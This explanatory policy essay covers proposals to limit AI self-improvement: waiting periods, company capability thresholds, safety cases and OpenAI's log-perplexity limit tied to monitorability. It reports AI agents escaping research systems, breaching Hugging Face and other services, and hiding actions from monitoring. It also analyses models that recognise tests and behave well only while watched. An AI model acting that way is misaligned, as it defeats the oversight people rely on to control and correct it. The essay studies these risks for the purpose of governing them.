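The disadvantage of waiting depends on how far ahead a developer is. In his November essay, Amodei said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. If a country has a 180-day lead and its developers wait 90 days between generations, a foreign rival that works at the same speed without waiting would catch up after two generations. With a 14-day wait, the lead would last for about thirteen generations. If two American companies are 60 days apart and only the leader waits, a single 90-day wait would put it behind.

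This objection to waiting alone is serious, and the companies' conduct supports it. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, Freedom Bunker reports, while Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The releases suggest that Google felt no need to match the delay, although releasing models is not the same as automating research. An agreement between the companies might break competition law, which normally forbids rivals to hold back together. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

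A domestic law would remove the problem between American companies but not the one with China, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that export controls and similar measures could protect it. Ball suggests starting with the United States and China, because many other countries would follow them. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, doubts that a race would have a winner and fears that "we will all lose together", which would make the lead worth much less than it seems.

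Carroll's reply works if the leaders of both countries believe it. A government that puts the risk of losing control at 1 per cent may still prefer to race, and it may worry more about a rival's success than its own failure. The objection therefore still applies to a non-binding restriction, particularly one with no inspection. It shows that a shared rule would be hard to get, not that it would be undesirable.

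Critics also suspect the leading companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company was ahead and preparing to sell shares when he called for everyone to slow down. A rule that slows all companies equally tends to keep them in the same order. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulation would let laboratories with "armies of lawyers" write the rules and shut others out. He also asks who would oversee the officials with the power to stop development. These are good reasons to keep the companies from writing or enforcing the limit, as Karpf wants, but not to think the danger is invented, since a leading company can profit from a rule that is also needed.

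### Waiting for a proof that may never come

OpenAI's phrase "unless and until it can be done safely" sets no date. If "safely" requires proof that successors will keep the right goals, and if there is no theory from which to prove it, the restriction is in effect a permanent ban. IDAIS set a less strict condition by accepting "rigorous empirical evaluations" as an alternative to quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

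Some people would be content with a permanent ban. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says experts disagree over whether the chance of advanced AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it immediately. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in his post on the letter, Soares also says human security measures would be futile once self-improvement began in earnest. He does not see the possibility that the proof may never come as an objection to a restriction, because he thinks nobody should go ahead without proof.

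Amodei believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover he was wrong. The criticism is fair because saying Anthropic would stop is reassuring only if the company has decided in advance what would change its mind.

Drug regulation offers a middle way. Regulators let a company test a drug on a few people, then on more, and approve it if the benefits seem to outweigh the harms, without requiring proof that it is safe. A developer could likewise let small models improve themselves in isolation before trying larger ones. But small models may stay under control only because they are small, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated. If a restriction is meant to be temporary, its wording needs to specify what evidence would end it. The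 companies' safety cases are an early attempt to specify that evidence.

### Stopping one person short of full autonomy

The last objection is that OpenAI's restriction might hardly restrict anything. A company could let AI choose the research, run it and train the next model, then ask one employee to approve the result. This would have most of the speed and danger of fully autonomous RSI without violating the restriction. The objection is correct about the wording, since no definition of adequate human review exists yet. Requiring human assistance, as the Beijing statement does, would help a little, but the company could give the employee a trivial task.

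Amodei proposes instead to limit the speed of the self-improvement loop, whatever its degree of autonomy. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own delay could grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes how much shorter the 14 days are than the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

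A waiting period caps the number of model generations per year, however autonomy is defined. If each model has to wait 14 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year, even if the research takes no time. With a 90-day wait, there can be at most four. An inspector also needs to establish only two dates, when training ended and when the model first worked on a successor, and doesn't have to judge how carefully someone read a plan.

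A company could still get around the wait by having the previous model continue research during it, or by training a series of small updates and claiming that none of them advances the frontier. A two-week wait would also allow 26 generations a year, so it would matter only if AI research had already become far faster than it is today. The wait is useful only if people can learn something during it, and two weeks is not much longer than OpenAI took to trace an attack by its own agents. Even so, a long wait would restrict nearly autonomous research as well as the fully autonomous kind, while OpenAI's wording restricts only the latter. A standard could include both rules, and the wait would be easier for inspectors to check.

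### Bills in Congress and the states

No legislature seems to have taken up a bill that specifically restricts fully autonomous self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the closest bill, which would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". On that description, the bill would ban a kind of system however people built it, whereas OpenAI wants to restrict a method of building systems. Under the bill, a company might let AI design a series of successors and learn only after training one of them that it was illegal.

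Other proposals rely mainly on testing and oversight. In June, Amodei wanted the US government to require tests for several dangers, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay contains a restriction, the mandatory waiting period, but he called it an early outline of possible legislation, and it would need a sponsor and a text. On September 9, Lehane said several serious proposals on frontier safety were taking shape in Congress, but he didn't mention one that would limit self-improvement. The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed that day cover independent assessment of AI, standards for auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes.

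A state such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters, might limit autonomous self-improvement before Congress does. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, while under OpenAI's June blueprint, federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks. California could therefore keep a stricter limit under Amodei's plan but might lose it under OpenAI's.

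## Company thresholds and safety cases for self-improvement

Until a legislature acts, the only limits on self-improvement are those companies set for themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each name a level of AI research ability that calls for extra precautions, but a speedup in AI research that crosses one company's threshold can fall far short of another's. A developer that reaches its threshold also needs a way to show that it can continue safely. OpenAI wants to use safety cases for this, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a given setting.

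### How each company words its threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. The April 2025 version seems to be in force. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November.

OpenAI counts a model as High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. In September the company said it had an "automated research intern", but someone would have to judge whether that system provides enough help to meet the threshold.

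A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other would be models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeping up that pace for several months. The second sign would come late, because a company that watched for three months to confirm it would by then have trained about three generations of models and made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 rate.

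Anthropic's threshold is much lower. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The two measures can differ widely; Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity gain was far above METR's estimate of how much faster capabilities were improving.

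Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers its laboratory Google DeepMind, has two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses the first if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated "substantially" from historical rates. Google does not quantify "substantially". It crosses the second if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

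The cost condition could exclude a model that most people would want to include. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year and AI could do all its work for $30 million. The model would not cross the threshold, even though Google would no longer need the team and a company racing its competitors might pay the extra $20 million. The phrase "any team" is also ambiguous, because it could mean one team or every team.

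If research at all three companies doubled in speed, Anthropic would be at its threshold, Google would have to decide whether the change counted as substantial, and OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speedup in its Critical definition. Each company would also rely largely on its own figures. Google argues that no outsider is likely to put more effort into automating AI research than it does, so its own progress is a fair guide to what its models can do. This is probably true, but outsiders can't see most of that progress.

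People can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even after an incident. Fortune (2026) reported such a dispute after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack was not Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another person in the article thought the Critical threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Experts can study the record a break-in leaves, but they would have less evidence for deciding whether an agent was a superhuman research scientist.

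### What a company must do at its threshold

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025, with a rewrite under way | 3.3, May 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Threshold for AI research | High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: full automation | AI doubles the rate of progress in capabilities | Substantial acceleration, or full automation of any team's work at similar cost |
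| Precautions | High: stronger security. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safety goals and published reports on risk | Stronger security, and a safety case before some uses |
| Must development halt? | Yes at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No firm pledge since February 2026 | No |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with a staff advisory group and a board committee | The company, with an outside trust able to request reviews | An internal "governance function" |
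| Allowance for rivals | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them | Does not promise to pause without a significant lead | May match the security of similar models |

As written, OpenAI's rule is the strictest. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach OpenAI's High capability threshold, and also during development for those that reach Critical. OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards for Critical models. But OpenAI itself decides what those safeguards are, and the forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified them.

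When a model crosses a threshold, Google's main response is to protect its parameters better against theft. On a scale adapted from the research organisation RAND, Google recommends security level 3 for the acceleration threshold and level 4 for the automation threshold. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4. Google also requires a safety case before it releases such a model or puts it to "high-risk" use internally, but not before "further development". Google might therefore need a safety case before using the model as a researcher, but could continue training it without one. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

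Google has an earlier warning level for models with enough situational awareness and stealth that it can't rule out their undermining human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before models reach any threshold.

All three companies allow themselves to do less if their rivals do less. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could release a model with Critical risk on these grounds, although the company had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

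This exception makes some sense for misuse but much less for self-improvement. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a poison, one more company withholding the same information achieves little. But a second laboratory that lost control of its research would create a second danger. Google seems to recognise this. It considers rivals' models when it judges its deployment safeguards against misuse, but not when it judges those for AI research. It still considers them when it judges security.

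Breaking one of these rules might now have legal consequences. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate document on complying with such laws, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. California might therefore be unable to fine OpenAI for breaking a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework, such as a promise to halt.

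### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier commitments were firmer. In 2023 it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

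Version 3 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

This is the collective-action problem again. But by Amodei's account, American developers are so close together that Anthropic would seldom have a lead large enough to oblige it to stop. In April, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a policy.

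Anthropic changed the research threshold in the same rewrite. The earlier policy had a lower threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work, and a higher one, for dramatic acceleration. If a model crossed the lower one, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, two weeks before version 3 took effect, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

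The old threshold wasn't much use because nobody could assess it, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as if the model had crossed it. A critic could still object that Anthropic changed the threshold just before a model would have crossed it. The new threshold is at least easier to measure, although METR's estimates fall on both sides of a doubling.

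Under version 3, Anthropic publishes detailed safety goals and reports that quantify the risk across its deployed models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of these reports and approve the reviewers. A review could expose a weak argument, but these powers don't allow the Trust to stop a training run.

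Anthropic said in November that it had met the doubling threshold, but its restraint that autumn was mostly voluntary. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company said its decision to delay its next round of training was independent of any security incident.

### From claim to evidence

A safety case is a developer's explanation of why it may go ahead even though its system has reached a threshold for concern. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

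The owner of a lift might begin by claiming that it won't fall while carrying up to eight people. Two further claims support this: the cables can hold several times the full load, and if they break, the brakes will grip the rails. A load test is the evidence for the first, and a brake test for the second. An inspector can dispute the tests or ask what happens if rust weakens both the cables and the brakes. If the owner later wants to carry twelve people, they have to start the argument again, because it covered only eight.

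*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to decide whether to develop a system as well as whether to deploy it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each generation of models brings new abilities, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

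Under the guidelines, several senior people would review the case, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), each would have a veto, and performance reviews for the leaders responsible for the run would take safety into account. Giving the head of safety a veto is better than holding a vote that research leaders could win. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, whereas a British oil company has to submit its safety case to a regulator.

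A safety case can also fail because people assume from the start that the system is safe. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case missed the danger largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. A company whose last ten training runs went well could easily make the same mistake.

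### A safety case for a run that AI helped to build

Suppose a developer wants to train model B. Its existing model A wrote most of the training tasks, graded the practice runs and helped build the monitoring. The main claim of the safety case might be that training B on a particular computer cluster for the next eight weeks is acceptably unlikely to cause a serious loss of control. The developer could support this with five claims, drawing on OpenAI's guidelines for most of the evidence.

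| Claim | Evidence | Is current evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training does not reward B for cheating or hiding things | Reviews of the tasks and graders | Partly |
| 2. B behaves as its developer intends | Tests of its behaviour during training | No, if B can recognise a test |
| 3. If B misbehaves, it can't get out | Attempts by other models to break out | Partly |
| 4. If B tries to get out, people can stop it in time | Drills and replays of past incidents | Mostly, for familiar incidents |
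| 5. A has not undermined the evidence for the other claims | Records of A's work, and tests of A | No |

For the first claim, OpenAI suggests having both AI agents and people clean up the training data, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. People can check only a sample. If A wrote 50,000 tasks and reviewers find nothing wrong in 500 chosen at random, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.6 per cent of the tasks are flawed. There could still be about 300 flawed tasks, and a model could learn to cheat from far fewer if cheating on them earned a high enough reward.

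The main weakness of the second claim is that B may recognise tests. Suppose B misbehaves in one of every 100 tasks it takes to be real, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The developer would see bad behaviour in one of every 500 tests and underestimate the problem fivefold. If B recognised only 10 per cent of tests, the measured rate would be 0.9 per cent, close to the true rate of 1 per cent. OpenAI proposes tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking the run if that rate reaches a set level.

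But the developer first has to know how often B recognises a test. A reader can count the times B writes "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, but written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, and B might recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during training it depends more on isolating and monitoring models. In safety-case terms, OpenAI is relying on claims 3 and 4 because it can't establish claim 2.

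For the third claim, OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from its research systems and fixes the weaknesses they find. This makes the systems safer, but fixing known flaws doesn't show how many remain. Two teams searching separately could provide a rough estimate. If one found 20 flaws, the other found 15 and three were on both lists, the standard estimate of the total would be 20 × 15 / 3, or 100, so about 68 would remain undiscovered. The true number could well be higher, since some flaws are harder for everyone to find. B may also become better than either team at finding flaws.

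The fourth claim has the best evidence. OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident with new monitoring, and the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. However, OpenAI designed the new monitoring after studying that incident, so the replay was an easy test. An incident in September is better evidence because nobody had planned it. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

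The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in use, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

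Automated research adds the fifth claim, and no method yet exists to establish it. OpenAI's guidelines include the useful precaution of tracking where a company has used each model, for example to generate training data or grade other models. If A later turned out to be flawed, the developer would know which parts of B's training to distrust, but only after discovering the flaw.

If the fifth claim fails, it could also cause several of the others to fail together. Suppose that B's training, its isolation and its monitoring each have a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that A has a flaw that makes all three fail, the overall chance rises to about 2.1 per cent, roughly 21 times as high. This matters because, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*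 (2026), OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". A developer could reduce the danger by having people, or at least a model from a different family, build and check one of the layers.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so OpenAI would write a safety case for training B but not for deploying A internally as a researcher. By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next, including from research to internal use. This closes much of the gap, provided the review covers what A will build as well as what it can access.

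### What stopped in August and September

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, but both pauses were short and neither covered all of its work. They are the best evidence so far on whether a frontier company will stop training when it is worried.

The first had two causes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, as Fortune (2026) reports, four other services. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was Critical for cybersecurity. The company had already stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

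OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold when the company described this on August 18. It restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, and OpenAI used most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra for its other models. The pause gave the company time to strengthen its controls, but it probably slowed OpenAI's overall research much less than readers might assume from the word "pause".

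August also tested the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development. If Astra was Critical, the rule required OpenAI to stop developing it until the company had specified adequate safeguards. By August 18, OpenAI had drawn up stricter requirements and was running some Astra training under them, while a significant number of other Astra jobs remained paused. OpenAI can reasonably say the rule worked as written, but it judged for itself whether the new safeguards were adequate, less than two weeks after raising the alarm.

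OpenAI estimated that its monitoring safeguards added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity they covered, so a rival that skipped monitoring could run about 120 agents for what OpenAI would spend on 100.

The second pause began on September 20, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI urgently stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Some of its models then broke out of the research systems, finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The company fixed these and restricted internet access further.

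OpenAI said it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, ending the pause after 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce this until October 23. It also held back the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

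These decisions show that a company can resist commercial pressure, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because OpenAI stopped after agents had escaped or a model had shown dangerous hacking skills. A lab that was gradually handing its research over to AI might have no such warning. Engineers could also find and repair OpenAI's problems in days. If OpenAI had stopped because it couldn't tell whether a model's goals were sound, nobody would know what it had to fix before restarting, or how long that might take.

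According to InfoCom, OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that companies share their limits.

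## OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared capability limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI on November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on a capability level that none would pass until they could monitor their models better. He would define the level largely by log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. Of the rules OpenAI has proposed for the whole industry, this one comes closest to specifying when developers should stop. But OpenAI hasn't yet proposed a figure for the limit or explained exactly what would let developers go past it.

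### How to calculate log-perplexity

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

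log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually appeared. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the three terms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity would be their average, 1.03. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.8, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

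OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code kept out of their training. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as Raschka's explanation of the chart assumes, the scores Pachocki gives convert as follows. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
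| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that solved open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Models Pachocki expects next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

These differences look tiny because they are averages per token. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 would typically give the correct passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it. There is no reason to expect abilities to change at a perplexity of 2, a round number that falls within the range Pachocki expects next.

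### Why Pachocki trusts one number

Pachocki describes AI development as pretraining a model to predict an enormous amount of data, then using methods such as prompting and reinforcement learning to bring out what the model can do. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, without anyone planning them. He also expects a prediction score to stay useful longer than benchmarks. It would make little sense to run GPT-2 on most of today's tests, and models had largely saturated the tests from GPT-2's time by around GPT-4.

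Pachocki's most striking evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it upgraded to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. That model began producing groundbreaking results, and staff watched the answers arrive one after another in a Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He accepts that this field depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, though probably not fast enough to keep up.

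This warning is plausible, but one sudden improvement at 0.76 is weak evidence for another at 0.70. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), believes Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts that it shows the lower score caused the breakthrough, since everything else about the models was also improving. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit in that range would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, unlike a threshold for a specific danger such as hacking.

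Developers may not have long to agree on a shared limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores for its released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A company would need almost three years to reduce log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

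Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, but says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. Raschka wants the same scores plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help separate the effects of more computing power and better ideas.

### A limit that applies however much AI does

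Pachocki wants a benchmark that works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". He agrees that companies should avoid full automation without human oversight. But he thinks people who discuss recursive self-improvement usually focus on how many human researchers AI can replace, and overlook a danger that could arise much earlier. AI might transform pretraining while people still do or supervise most other research.

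Two hypothetical laboratories both start at 0.76. At the first, people approve every step, but one of them tries an AI's suggestion about pretraining and the next model reaches 0.69. The second lets AI run everything, and after a year its best model has reached only 0.755. OpenAI's September restriction on fully autonomous self-improvement covers only the second laboratory, while a shared limit of 0.70 would cover only the first.

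An inspector applying the limit wouldn't need to decide whether the people who approved the research had understood it. But the second laboratory is a reason to keep the older restriction, because its AI could be building successors with nobody watching even if their scores hardly changed.

Amodei's proposed waiting period has a different weakness. It limits how often a new generation of models can appear, but not how much each generation can improve, so log-perplexity could fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a single generation. A limit on log-perplexity would address that. The waiting period would still help with improvements from outside pretraining, so the two rules could work together.

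OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. It also called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and require audits. If developers had to limit the fall in log-perplexity to 0.05 a year, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take more than 14 months, whether or not monitoring had improved. Under Pachocki's plan, it could take five months or ten years, depending on when developers reached the monitoring milestone. Tying the limit to monitoring fits the danger better, because models don't become easier to understand just because time passes. But companies would find it harder to plan for a pause with no end date, and the proposal no longer includes inspectors.

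### Monitoring as the condition for going further

Altman and Brockman want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people or tools can tell what a model is doing and why. They say models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to become even less reliable as models approach 0.70, partly because the models will more often recognise that someone is testing or training them.

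His example of a milestone is the development of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Developers would still need a way to test whether such a tool works. Outside testers might train 100 copies of a model to pursue a hidden aim, mix them with 900 ordinary copies, and require the monitor to find at least 95 of the altered copies while wrongly flagging no more than nine of the ordinary ones. The developers would also have to agree on how well the testers should hide the aims, since a monitor could pass an easy test and be useless in practice.

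Developers would also have to test the monitor on models that had not yet passed the limit, but it would need to work on models that had. A monitor that finds 95 of the altered copies at 0.71 might find only 60 at 0.66 if the stronger model is better at hiding. Pachocki hopes the first limit will lead to a series of limits. If these were close together, developers would have to repeat the test before monitoring had fallen far behind the models' abilities.

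Monitoring can't make a model safe by itself. It might reveal that a model intends to deceive its developers without giving them a way to change that. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which Altman names monitorability and alignment as near-term limits on progress. He calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

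Altman and Brockman's post also proposes a more ambitious principle, that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

Log-perplexity is poorly suited to setting a limit relative to human ability. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but unlike an IQ score, it doesn't compare performance with that of other people. People are bad at guessing the exact next token of a computer program, so GPT-3.5 would probably have beaten them at it, even though it was not superhuman in general. Someone would also have to choose the limit, which Altman and Brockman leave to "society".

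### Why the better predictor can have the worse score

Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare across companies because developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. They also divide text into tokens differently, which can reverse the ranking of two models.

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text, where a byte is roughly one English letter. The first company's tokens average 4 bytes each, so its model makes 250 predictions. With a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, its total error is 200, or 0.20 per byte. The second company's tokens average 5 bytes, so its model makes 200 predictions. With a log-perplexity of 0.90 per token, its total error is 180, or 0.18 per byte. The second model predicts the text better, even though its log-perplexity per token is higher. If developers had agreed not to go below 0.85 per token, only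 the weaker model would have broken the limit.

Such a gap exists between OpenAI and Anthropic. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so its models get lower scores per token. A limit in OpenAI's units would make Anthropic look closer to the line than it was. Anthropic would have good reason to reject such a limit, even if it agreed with the principle.

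Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring bits per byte instead. This means dividing the error per byte by the natural logarithm of 2, which gives about 0.29 for the first company in the example and 0.26 for the second. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Suleyman reports a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test data, about the same as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft could compare the models directly because OpenAI let it use the data and both companies use the same tokens.

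OpenAI's own past scores may be similarly distorted. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. If the new method needed 10 per cent fewer tokens, an equally good model's score would rise from 0.91 to 1.01, and the scores would understate the improvement after GPT-4. That could help explain why the scores barely moved for years, but not why they fell so steeply in 2026, unless OpenAI changed the method again.

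Using bits per byte would solve only the problem with tokens. OpenAI's models may also predict OpenAI's code better if they have trained on other code by the same engineers, so the comparison could be unfair to Microsoft. A common test text would remove that advantage, but a developer that had a copy could train on it. An AI safety institute could keep the text secret and run each company's model itself.

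The institute would need only the probabilities the model assigned, so it could skip most of the work of eliciting the model's best performance. The score would also be much easier to check than the share of a company's research done by AI, provided the company handed over the right model.

### Progress that the score misses

Pachocki also acknowledges that log-perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their scores. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could still have built most of the reasoning models of the next three years. Mowshowitz therefore thinks the measure misses "at least half the picture", though he considers it a good candidate for one of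 several measures.

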